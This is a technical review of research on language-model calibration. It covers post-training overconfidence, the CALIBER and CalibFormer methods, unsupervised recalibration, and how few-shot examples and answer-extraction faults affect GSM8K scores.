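Base models are not always well calibrated under few-shot prompting. LLaMA, also a base model, often had an ECE above 0.1 on classification tasks when given one to eight examples. Those prompts use a fixed set of label words in a layout that is rare in ordinary text, so they may not meet the theory's conditions.

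### Rewards and reasoning

Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. The theory does not require this, but it gives no reason to expect calibration after post-training, because much of post-training rewards good answers instead of minimising the log loss. Suppose a model has two candidate answers, with a 60% and a 40% chance of being right. Giving them in those proportions minimises the log loss, but the model would then be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). It would be right 60% of the time if it always gave the likelier answer, so rewards push it towards doing that. Its samples would then all agree, although it would be right on only 60% of such questions.

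A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B supports this explanation. The base model and a version fine-tuned with the log loss on example conversations were both better calibrated than a version that also underwent direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses.

The poorer calibration of Alpaca and Vicuna is harder to explain, because their developers also used the log loss. The log loss may favour calibration only on text like the fine-tuning data. Those data consisted of another model's answers, which may be worded equally confidently whether or not LLaMA has learned the facts. A small model trained to imitate them could become overconfident on exam questions. Neither study tested this explanation.

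Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration on mathematics, even in base models. This fits the condition, since a model that needs to work through a problem usually cannot predict its final answer beforehand. To test the condition directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question. On school mathematics, the models and answer styles for which the add-ons predicted best also had the lowest calibration error.

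The base models were underconfident when they reasoned, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found LLaMA overconfident after writing explanations. The two studies measured confidence differently. Zhang and colleagues used the probability of the answer letter after a single explanation, which is high once the explanation has reached an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the answers from 50 separate lines of reasoning. On school mathematics, the most common answer was nearly always right, but many samples disagreed with it. If the most common answer appears in 60% of the samples and is right 98% of the time, the model is badly underconfident by this measure.

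### The chat format and the model's own answers

Post-trained models normally receive prompts in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Either the training or the format could be responsible for the poor calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two by testing post-trained models with and without the format. The prompts contained MMLU questions and no solved examples, and confidence was the probability of the answer letter. These are the ECEs:

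| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Post-training accounts for more than four fifths of the average increase, and the chat format for the rest. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 72% with post-training, then to 73% with the chat format. The smaller Gemma model was right 58% of the time, so its ECE of 0.421 means it was almost completely certain of every answer.

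The paper says these figures cover all four options, as OpenAI's do, but at least one of them cannot. The smaller Gemma's Brier score in the chat format is 0.416, while a model with its accuracy could score at most 0.32 if its four probabilities summed to one. The figures make sense if they cover only the chosen answers, but then they are not directly comparable with GPT-4's.

The next experiment tested whether a model is more confident in an answer when the answer appears to be its own. The researchers placed each of the four options either in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a percentage it stated, and a phrase it chose, from "very low" to "very high".

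Average confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's message by 16, 18 and 27 percentage points respectively, and the ECE by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26. The ECE based on stated percentages rose by only 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B, which could be due to chance, but by 0.35 for Qwen3 30B. The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2, with increases in ECE of 0.08 to 0.11, and in the open models on school mathematics and on questions without listed options.

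Since only one option can be right, the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, they totalled 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answers and 198% to 315% when the assistant did. A tendency to agree with the user would have made the totals higher when the user supplied the answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models treat having given an answer as evidence that it is right.

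The prompts for stated percentages differed slightly in wording as well as in where the answer appeared. One version asked how confident the model was that "your answer" was correct, and the other asked about "the answer". The wording may have contributed to the effect.

The finding suggests a simple remedy, which is to copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask how likely it is to be right. This lowers confidence without retraining. It is less clear how much this helps in practice, because three of the four options in the main test were wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence would also lower the ECE. The researchers did not report whether the change helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

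### Stated confidence, with and without examples

Commercial chat models often do not provide token probabilities, so most users have to rely on the confidence a model states in its answers. The argument about log loss does not cover stated confidence. A model that predicts text well will write "80% sure" about as often as people do in similar passages, and that frequency may be unrelated to how often the model itself is right.

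Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, tested whether GPT-3 could learn to state how likely each of its answers to arithmetic questions was to be right. They fine-tuned it on addition and subtraction, using its actual accuracy on each type of question as the target confidence. They then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a number below 621.

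The fine-tuned model's skill carried over to questions with several correct answers (a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.341 for always stating its average accuracy on the training questions) but not to multiplication and division (0.155, compared with 0.153 for the constant forecast). GPT-3's calibration under the same shifts came close to the fine-tuned model's when its prompt contained 50 examples that each included a confidence.

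Three examples had less effect in the newer test, *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, where they helped slightly on school mathematics (GSM8K) and hurt slightly on trivia. The researchers asked the model for its confidence before it answered, then compared that confidence with the share of 100 sampled answers that were right. This makes the Brier scores lower than they would be for single answers. For example, a model that states 60% and is right in 60 of 100 samples scores a perfect 0 here, but its expected score on a single answer would be 0.24.

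The last column of the table gives the score for always stating the model's average accuracy on the dataset, calculated from other figures in the paper:

| Dataset and model | No examples | Three examples | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Olmo 3 7B | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 8B | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| GSM8K, gpt-oss-20b | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
| TriviaQA, Olmo 3 7B | 0.272 | 0.280 | 0.191 |
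| TriviaQA, Qwen3 8B | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.192 |
| TriviaQA, gpt-oss-20b | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.158 |

Most of the changes are tiny, and the differences between models matter much more. Only gpt-oss-20b beat the constant forecast. With or without examples, the other two would have done better on both datasets by giving the same confidence for every question. On GSM8K all three models were right more than 93% of the time, so high confidence was nearly always safe, and the good scores there are weak evidence of whether a model can recognise a question it will get wrong.

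### Eleven models and a "one-shot" prompt

Michael and colleagues compared the stated confidence of 11 post-trained models released up to mid-2025. Averaged over six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. The researchers describe their prompts as one-shot, but the example is a blank form showing where the question, answer and confidence should go, with no solved question. The prompts are therefore zero-shot in the usual sense, and the results do not show how solved examples would change these figures.

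The average combines tasks with very different results. On logic puzzles from the law school admission test, GPT-4o's stated confidence was 86% and its accuracy was 36%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 98% and 97%. On easy science questions, the stated confidence of OpenAI's o3 was 83% and its accuracy was 98%. The puzzle results cover only 86 of the original 230 questions, because the researchers excluded any question for which a model failed to give a readable response.

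To vary difficulty without changing the kind of question, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. They took the true chances from official life tables. The models' confidence rose as the margin widened, but less than it should have. Average confidence went from 34% for a margin of one year to 80% for 20 years, while the true chance went from 10% to 92%.

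On this task, reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for ordinary chat models. Some reasoning models appeared to have memorised the life tables, which would have helped them. But overconfidence on the hard versions remained when the researchers excluded responses that showed signs of memorisation.

Another of the six tests asked models to judge answers, 52% of which were correct, and told each model that it had given the answers itself. Claude Sonnet 4 stated an average confidence of 96%, GPT-4o 76% and o3 54%. The findings of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have inflated some of these figures, but o3's result shows that such instructions need not make a model much overconfident.

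### A record of past guesses in the prompt

Ordinary solved examples leave out a model's mistakes. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, put a record of its past guesses, right and wrong, in the prompt. The model first plays 50 rounds of a game with multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. In each round it chooses an answer, states a confidence $c$ and receives a score. With $k$ options, the score is proportional to

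$$\log_2(kc) \text{ if right}, \qquad \log_2\frac{k(1-c)}{k-1} \text{ if wrong}.$$

With four options and the scale used in the game, a right answer at 90% confidence earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, the gain is 60 and the loss is 187. The expected score is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

The record of all 50 rounds then goes in front of every new question. It lists the model's choices, confidences and scores, with running averages and a verdict such as "overconfident". The full method also tells the model to think step by step. Fang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on four post-trained models, with exam, trivia and school mathematics questions:

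| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| With the record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| With both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Reasoning alone produced about 80% of the total reduction in ECE, probably mainly by making the answers more accurate. Accuracy rose by 14 points and ECE fell by 14.5 points, which is roughly what would happen if overconfident models stated the same confidence but were right more often. The record lowered ECE by a further 3.6 points and slightly reduced AUROC.

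The record's contribution is still useful because it carried over from a game about misconceptions to other subjects. Ten rounds generally worked about as well as 50. The game needs questions with known answers, but they don't have to come from the user's own task.

The scoring formula seems to matter little. Fang and colleagues also tried a rule that adds $c - 1/k$ for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. This rule rewards overconfidence, though they describe it as rewarding honesty. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of $0.4(c - 1/k)$, which is highest at the greatest confidence the game allows. Yet the ECE was only 0.011 worse on average with this rule, so the models may have responded mostly to the running averages and verdicts.

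### Training for calibration

Developers can also make calibration part of post-training. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The models state their confidence once before reasoning and again after answering. The reward for the first confidence depends on its squared distance from the proportion of correct answers among those sampled for that problem. The target for the second is 1 if the answer given was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A further reward for correct answers keeps the model from earning points by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

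The researchers then tested the models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, without any further training. The table gives the ECE of the later confidence, and compares the method with training that rewards only correct answers:

| Test | 7B before | 7B, correctness only | 7B, CALIBER | 30B before | 30B, correctness only | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
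| Mathematics | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.399 |

Rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse in every case, most of all outside mathematics. The calibration rewards reversed this but slightly lowered accuracy. On mathematics, the two models scored 0.9 and 1.6 points lower than with the correctness reward alone.

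Much of the improvement carried over to the new subjects, but calibration error was usually several times higher there than on mathematics. The mathematics figures also look slightly better than they should, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which version of each model to keep.

Matching each confidence to its own target helped calibration transfer to other datasets. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the 7-billion-parameter model was about as well calibrated on mathematics, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024, but both models had a higher ECE on the three other datasets.

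Better calibration did not always come with better discrimination. On GPQA, the smaller model's AUROC was 0.584 before the training and 0.585 after, so the model had learned to state lower confidence in general without getting better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. On TriviaQA, the larger model's AUROC rose from 0.597 to 0.857, which made its stated confidence more useful for making that distinction.

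The training transferred poorly to SimpleQA. Both models were right about 5% of the time, but the trained models' Brier scores were 0.163 and 0.214, much worse than the score of about 0.05 that a constant forecast of 5% would have had. They had learned to give lower confidence in their answers to mathematics problems, but their confidence on SimpleQA did not fall enough to reflect how much harder those questions were for them.

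Simple predictors fitted to a model's internal values can fail even more badly. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, such a predictor, trained on gpt-oss-20b's results in school mathematics, had a Brier score of 0.029 on school mathematics, 0.040 on harder mathematics and 0.863 on SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, it predicted near-certain success on questions the model got right 4% of the time.

Errors this large are easy to detect with a few labelled answers from the new subject. The larger CALIBER model's average confidence on SimpleQA was probably close to 45%. At that confidence, about nine answers in a sample of 20 should be right, but only about one would have been.

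## CalibFormer: correcting confidence with the examples already in the prompt

A user with only twenty labelled examples must choose between putting them all in the prompt, where they help the model answer, and holding some back to measure how far its confidence is off. Scaling-binning worked for Zhang and colleagues because they had labelled training data to spare.

Twenty held-back examples may be too few to fit a temperature. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) fitted one to 20 labelled questions from each of 2,000 mixtures of exam subjects. This raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) of Google's PaLM 2-Large from 0.063 to 0.079, and that of LLaMA-65B from 0.109 to 0.120. They chose the temperature with the lowest ECE on the 20 questions, but ECE measured on so few answers is mostly due to chance.

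Dhar and colleagues use the same examples for both purposes. A language model processes its prompt from left to right, so it computes a probability for each possible label of an example before the correct label appears. The software normally discards these predictions, but a program can mark each one right or wrong by comparing it with the correct label that comes next in the prompt. A prompt with twenty examples therefore yields twenty marked predictions, each made using the examples before it.

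*Surprise Calibration*, the 2025 paper on order-related bias, had already used these predictions. Its method treats a low probability for the true label as a surprise that should shift the label probabilities. However, the method is aimed at accuracy and needs separate training for every pair of model and task. Dhar and colleagues designed CalibFormer to be a single calibrator for any model and any classification task.

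### Five numbers for each example

CalibFormer is a small network that estimates the probability that the language model's answer to the test question is right. Its input contains no text, only five numbers for each position in the prompt. Suppose a model gets the first and third of three film reviews right and the second wrong, then gives its answer to the test review a probability of 0.95:

| Position | Top label's probability | Second label's probability | Previous answer right? | Probability of previous true label | Squared shortfall of that probability from 1 |
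|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Review 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Review 3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Test review | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

The last three numbers in the first row are placeholders, since nothing precedes the first review. All five numbers lie between 0 and 1 regardless of the subject or the number of labels, so the same network can handle film reviews with two labels or customer requests with sixty.

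The network is a transformer with 12 layers and 0.61 million parameters. At each position $t$ it sees only the rows up to that point and outputs $\hat{c}_t$, its estimate of the probability that the language model's answer there is right. With $a_t$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $k$ examples in the prompt, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=6}^{k+1} \bigl[a_t \log \hat{c}_t + (1-a_t)\log(1-\hat{c}_t)\bigr].$$

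This is the log loss again. The sum leaves out the first five positions, where the network would have little evidence from the prompt and would have to rely on what it memorised from the training tasks. Dhar and colleagues found that including these positions led to shortcuts that generalised poorly.

### Altered confidences and labels

The training data came from three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b) on ten datasets, with 5,000 prompts for each pair of model and dataset. All three models were overconfident in similar ways. A calibrator trained on their outputs alone could learn to lower every confidence, which would be a mistake with a model that is already well calibrated. Dhar and colleagues therefore altered the data in two ways.

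The first alteration divides all the logits in a prompt by one random temperature. The upper limit on this temperature rises with the model's average confidence. At an average confidence of 0.9, the limit is about 1.9, which would lower a two-label probability of 0.95 to 0.82. The calibrator thus receives the same right and wrong answers with less confident predictions.

The second alteration replaces the true labels with labels drawn at random from the model's own probabilities, after a temperature has flattened them. Without flattening, a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.95 would be "true" 95% of the time, so the model would be perfectly calibrated. A mild temperature keeps it nearly calibrated. At a temperature of 3, the same label would be "true" only 73% of the time, and the model would look badly overconfident.

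### From one confidence to a full set of probabilities

CalibFormer outputs a single confidence, but some uses require a probability for every label. Dhar and colleagues search for the one multiplier that, applied to all the logits, gives the top label the desired probability. Suppose there are two labels and the confidence should fall from 0.95 to 0.70. The difference between the two logits must then shrink from $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ to $\log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85$, so the multiplier is $0.85/2.94$, or about 0.29, which is equivalent to a temperature of about 3.5. With three labels at 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the multiplier would be 0.41 and the new probabilities 0.70, 0.19 and 0.11.

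Like any temperature, the multiplier cannot change which label ranks first, so with two labels it cannot push the top label's probability below 0.5. If CalibFormer estimates a 40% chance that the top label is right, the other label is the better choice, but the final probabilities will both be close to 0.5.

### Results on other models and tasks

Dhar and colleagues tested CalibFormer on four models and eight datasets that they had not used in training. The tasks were deciding whether to call a software tool, choosing the tool, detecting harmful content (two datasets), sorting requests to a voice assistant, answering medical exam questions, answering common-sense questions, and identifying counterfactual statements in product reviews. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, on only four of the eight datasets, with five to eight examples per prompt.

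They compared CalibFormer with two ways of fitting a temperature to the prompt's examples. One uses the same in-order predictions as CalibFormer. The other predicts each example from a fixed number of the others, so that no prediction suffers from having too few examples before it. The table gives the average ECE in %, in a smoothed version that needs no bins:

| Model | Examples | Uncorrected | Temperature, in order | Temperature, fixed number | CalibFormer |
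|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Random | 25.7 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Similar | 18.3 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Random | 20.9 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Similar | 18.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Random | 10.2 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Similar | 8.3 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Random | 12.2 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Similar | 10.2 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 4.0 |

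"Similar" examples are those whose text most resembles the test question. Finding them requires a large pool of labelled examples, so the rows for random examples are the relevant ones for a user who has only twenty. Similar examples also raised Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 59.0% to 69.8%, which may explain most of the fall in its uncorrected ECE.

For Phi-4-mini and Gemma, the better temperature method achieved 81% to 90% of CalibFormer's improvement, so most of the benefit for these models comes from using the prompt's examples at all. Li and colleagues' failure with 20 examples fits this, because their models started with much lower errors and there was less error for a noisy correction to remove.

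The Brier score separates the methods more clearly. Dhar and colleagues add up the squared errors over all labels, so their scores can reach 2. With random examples, fitting a temperature lowered Gemini's ECE but worsened its Brier score from 0.246 to 0.254 or 0.261. CalibFormer improved the Brier score to 0.223. The pattern was the same for Qwen3.5. A temperature fitted to a handful of predictions will be too high for some prompts and too low for others. These errors can cancel when ECE averages over answers with similar confidence, but each one counts in the Brier score.

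Two other baselines did much worse on Phi-4-mini. Averaging the predictions over five random orders of the examples lowered the ECE only from 25.7% to 21.4%, and it requires five runs of the model. The label-bias correction of Jang and colleagues, which had raised the ECE, also lowered accuracy from 59.0% to 56.2%.

CalibFormer had the lowest ECE, or tied for it, in 41 of the 48 combinations of open model, dataset and type of example. The uncorrected Qwen3.5 did better in three of the others:

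| Dataset and examples | Uncorrected Qwen3.5 | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews, random | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Product reviews, similar | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Medical questions, similar | 4.4 | 5.6 |

Dhar and colleagues say such differences are generally within the standard error. But their appendix labels the spreads as standard deviations over ten repetitions, which would make the 2.0-point gap on product reviews more than four standard errors. So CalibFormer probably does sometimes make a well-calibrated model slightly worse, though temperature scaling did more damage in all three cases.

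### What generalises is the correction

The language model in these tests still gets examples from the task it has to do. Only the calibrator is transferred to new tasks and models, and it too gets some evidence about each new task, from the marked predictions. It has to learn only how such evidence relates to the chance that the next answer is right.

A single prompt provides little evidence about a model's accuracy. If the model gets 14 of 20 examples right, the standard error of its accuracy is about ten percentage points. The early predictions also come from prompts with few examples, so they may understate how well the model does with all twenty. A calibrator can learn to allow for both problems by training on other tasks, whereas a temperature fitted from scratch is based only on the twenty results.

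Two of the eight test datasets were not very new tasks, because they concern harmful content and the training data included a toxicity dataset. Medical questions and tool use are better tests, because no training dataset resembles them. With random examples, CalibFormer cut Phi-4-mini's ECE from 21.8% to 6.6% on medical questions and from 23.0% to 5.1% on choosing a tool. On deciding whether to call a tool, it cut ECE from 36.4% to 13.1%, but both temperature methods did better.

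Dhar and colleagues also changed the calibrator one part at a time. These results are averages over the three open models, with 5 to 15 examples per prompt:

| Calibrator | ECE (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.1 |
| CalibFormer | 5.4 |
| Only the top probability and whether the previous answer was right | 5.5 |
| Logistic regression on averages of the five numbers | 5.7 |
| No altered confidences or labels | 5.7 |
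| Half the training datasets | 5.8 |
| Output is a temperature instead of a confidence | 7.5 |
| Numerical representations of the text added | 8.5 |

Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, achieved 97% of the improvement, so the transformer matters much less than learning from marked predictions on many tasks. Adding information about the text made the calibrator worse on new tasks, apparently because it memorised the training subjects. When Dhar and colleagues scrambled that information during training to prevent this, the ECE fell back to 5.7%.

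### Token probabilities, fixed prompts and mismatched inputs

CalibFormer needs a list of possible labels and a probability for each. When labels have several tokens, Dhar and colleagues arrange them as a tree. For the labels "card_arrived", "card_declined" and "card_in_transit", the model chooses between "arrived", "declined" and "in" after "card". Only "transit" can follow "in", so it gets a probability of 1 and does not lower the probability of the longer label. The method does not extend directly to free text, because there is no list of possible answers and an answer may be partly right.

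An open model can supply the probabilities at every position in one run. Gemini returned them only for newly generated tokens, so every prompt with $k$ examples needed $k$ extra calls. Newer Gemini models and OpenAI's reasoning models often return none. Dhar and colleagues tried replacing the probabilities with frequencies from 20 sampled labels on Phi-4-mini, and CalibFormer handled the sampling noise better than temperature scaling did. This method requires 420 short answers for a prompt with twenty examples, but a user who keeps the same examples could reuse 400 of them for the next question.

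Keeping the same examples has a drawback too. The tests drew new examples for every question, so lucky and unlucky prompts balanced out in the averages. With one fixed prompt, every test question shares the same twenty marked predictions. If the model happened to do unusually well on those, all its corrected confidences would tend to be too high. The ECE for someone using a fixed prompt is probably higher than the values in the table.

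Nobody yet knows how CalibFormer behaves when the test inputs differ from the examples. Suppose a model is right on 90% of film reviews and 50% of kettle reviews, and the prompt contains film reviews. About 18 of the 20 marked predictions will be right, and CalibFormer's only evidence of how the model does on kettles will be the model's probabilities for the kettle review being tested. If these are as high as usual, the corrected confidence will be close to 0.9.

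### Corrections from unlabelled questions

Unlabelled questions are usually easier to collect than labelled ones, and they can come from the data the user wants to classify. Besides fitting temperatures, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict, from 20 unlabelled questions, how accurate a particular language model would be above each level of confidence. In effect, this predictor identifies the subject of the questions and applies what it has learned about the language model's confidence on that subject. It lowered the ECE from 0.063 to 0.053 for PaLM 2 and from 0.109 to 0.074 for LLaMA-65B. On text genres and languages it had not trained on, its thresholds for 90% accuracy succeeded for 74% of mixtures, compared with 63% for a single curve fitted to all the data. But each language model needs its own predictor.

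A related method predicts only a model's overall few-shot accuracy on a new task. Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, trained simple predictors on the spread of OPT and LLaMA models' confidences across other tasks. On average, the predictions were about as accurate as estimates from 40 labelled test answers per task. The method can help a user decide whether to use the model, but not which answers to check.

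A base model can also help correct a post-trained model's confidence, since base models are often better calibrated. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) fits the post-trained model's temperature on unlabelled questions where the two models give the same answer. With Gemma 3 12B as the base model, this cut GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

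Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found confidence derived from base models poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they studied. They instead sample two answers to each unlabelled question and record whether the two agree. One pair says little, but over many questions the rate of agreement at each level of confidence gives an estimate of self-consistency, which serves as a substitute for accuracy. The researchers either recalibrate token probabilities this way or first train a new score on the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes while answering. On questions like those used for fitting, recalibration cut the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069. The results after a shift were less good:

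| Shift | Raw token probability | Recalibrated | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between groups of languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Between mathematics datasets | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Between question-answering datasets | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

Between mathematics datasets, the recalibrated confidences were worse than the raw ones, so a correction fitted to the wrong data can do harm.

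### Hidden states and outside judges

Some calibrators use hidden states and need no examples from the new task. *Thermometer* (2024) trains a small network on a model's internal features across many tasks to choose a temperature for a new task. Because these features differ between models, the network works only with the model it was built for.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained a small network on hidden states from Qwen3 8B while the model was learning mathematics by reinforcement, so the training data included many of the model's early mistakes. One version had an average ECE of 0.103 on mathematics and 0.104 on factual questions. A similar network trained only on the finished model's answers had an ECE of 0.120 on mathematics and 0.176 on factual questions. Discrimination transferred less well than calibration. The first network's AUROC was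 0.884 on mathematics, but on factual questions even the best version reached only 0.726. In *Shared Doubt* (2026), a predictor of this kind also worked across languages, though least well for the most distant ones.

An outside judge that reads only text has the opposite weakness. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained one on questions and answers from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Its ranking transferred well, with an AUROC of 0.862 on new answers from those models and 0.814 on answers from thirteen others. Its probabilities transferred poorly, with an average ECE of 0.259 on four of the new models, and reducing that to between 0.06 and 0.08 took 100 labelled answers from each model. CalibFormer gets its information about a new model from the five to twenty labels already in the prompt, but its problem is easier because it has a fixed list of labels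 and access to their probabilities.

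## Newer models that can do worse with examples

Few-shot prompts became the usual way to test language models because a base model that sees no examples may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. The best-known benchmark built on this convention is *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), which Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford released in 2022. They tested 30 models on 16 core sets of tasks, usually with five examples in the prompt. Besides accuracy, they scored calibration and robustness to changes such as typing errors, which few other benchmarks did.

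Post-training weakens the case for examples because a post-trained model can follow a written instruction. Developers have also trained many such models on worked solutions, so the models write out their steps without a demonstration. Even so, the convention survived, and in 2024 Mistral AI and Alibaba still used few-shot prompts for the official mathematics results of their Mathstral and Qwen2.5 models.

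### Three models on school mathematics

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested whether examples still help on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They used three mid-sized models from 2024, with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mathstral, which Mistral tuned for mathematics, and the more general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The prompts contained 1 to 16 random examples, and the researchers averaged over ten runs. The table gives accuracy in %, using the best result for each kind of example:

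| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| With examples from the dataset | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| With the model's own solutions as examples | 83.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 |
| With its own step-by-step solutions as examples | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Mathstral scored nearly ten points lower with examples from the dataset than with no examples, even though taking the best of several results favours the few-shot prompts. Pushkin and colleagues could not reproduce Mistral's official few-shot figure of 77.1%, but even that figure is almost seven points below the model's score with no examples.

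Qwen's score fell much less. In the table from Pushkin and colleagues, its best score with dataset examples is 87.6%, one point below its score without examples, although they write in the text that it reached at most 83.4%. On a test set of about 1,300 problems, a one-point difference could be due to chance.

Examples raised Llama's score by 13 points, but a five-word phrase raised it by 14. The model probably needed a cue to work through the problem before answering. On one problem about mixing drinks, it first gave a wrong answer, then worked out the right one, and then returned to the wrong one.

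### 3% or 87% from the same solutions

With one example from the dataset, Qwen scored either 3.0% or 86.9%, depending only on how the researchers extracted its answers. Solutions in GSM8K end with four hash signs followed by the answer. One method searched Qwen's response for that marker and counted the answer as wrong if it was missing. The other asked Qwen to state its final answer as a single number. Both methods started from the same solutions:

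| Examples | Accuracy, search for marker | No valid answer found | Accuracy, follow-up request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 96.5% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 16.1% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 4.6% | 84.5% |

The gain in the second column with 16 examples came from Qwen learning to write the marker, not from getting better at solving school mathematics problems. Of the valid answers that the search found, about 86% were right with one example and 85% with 16.

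Under the marker search, an explicit instruction about the answer format raised Qwen's one-example score from 3.0% to 83.3%, above the 81.1% that Qwen reached with 16 examples and no instruction. Under the follow-up request, though, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 83.4%, so following a format may itself make the solutions slightly worse.

With the follow-up request, fewer than 1% of Mathstral's answers were invalid, yet its accuracy stayed between 72% and 74%, so faulty extraction does not explain its loss. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the loss to a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples guide a model to write out its steps but also lead it to adopt somebody else's style, so they only distract a model that already writes out its steps.

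Results with examples the models wrote themselves support this explanation. The researchers had each model solve the 7,500 training problems and used the solutions that reached the correct answer as examples. Given 16 examples, Mathstral scored 83.6% with its own solutions and 72.3% with the dataset's. However, a model's solutions can differ from the dataset's in length and detail as well as style, and the researchers did not test these differences separately.

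How much self-written examples help also depends on how well the model writes them. Llama's ordinary solutions were worse examples than the dataset's, and its accuracy fell from 77.7% with four of its own solutions to 72.8% with 16. When it wrote the solutions after the phrase "Let's think step by step", it reached its best accuracy, 84.4%, with 16 of them.

### A grading fault that favoured examples

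Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a grading fault with the opposite effect. Popular testing software for GSM8K takes the last number in a response as the answer. Without examples, models often put the answer in a LaTeX box, as instructed, and the software could take a different number. Examples led the models to end with the answer, so few-shot prompts looked better. When Cheng and colleagues changed the software to read the number in the box, the prompt without examples scored higher.

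A benchmark score can therefore understate a model's ability either with examples or without them, depending on which format the grader expects. Checking a sample of the responses marked wrong would show whether this has happened.

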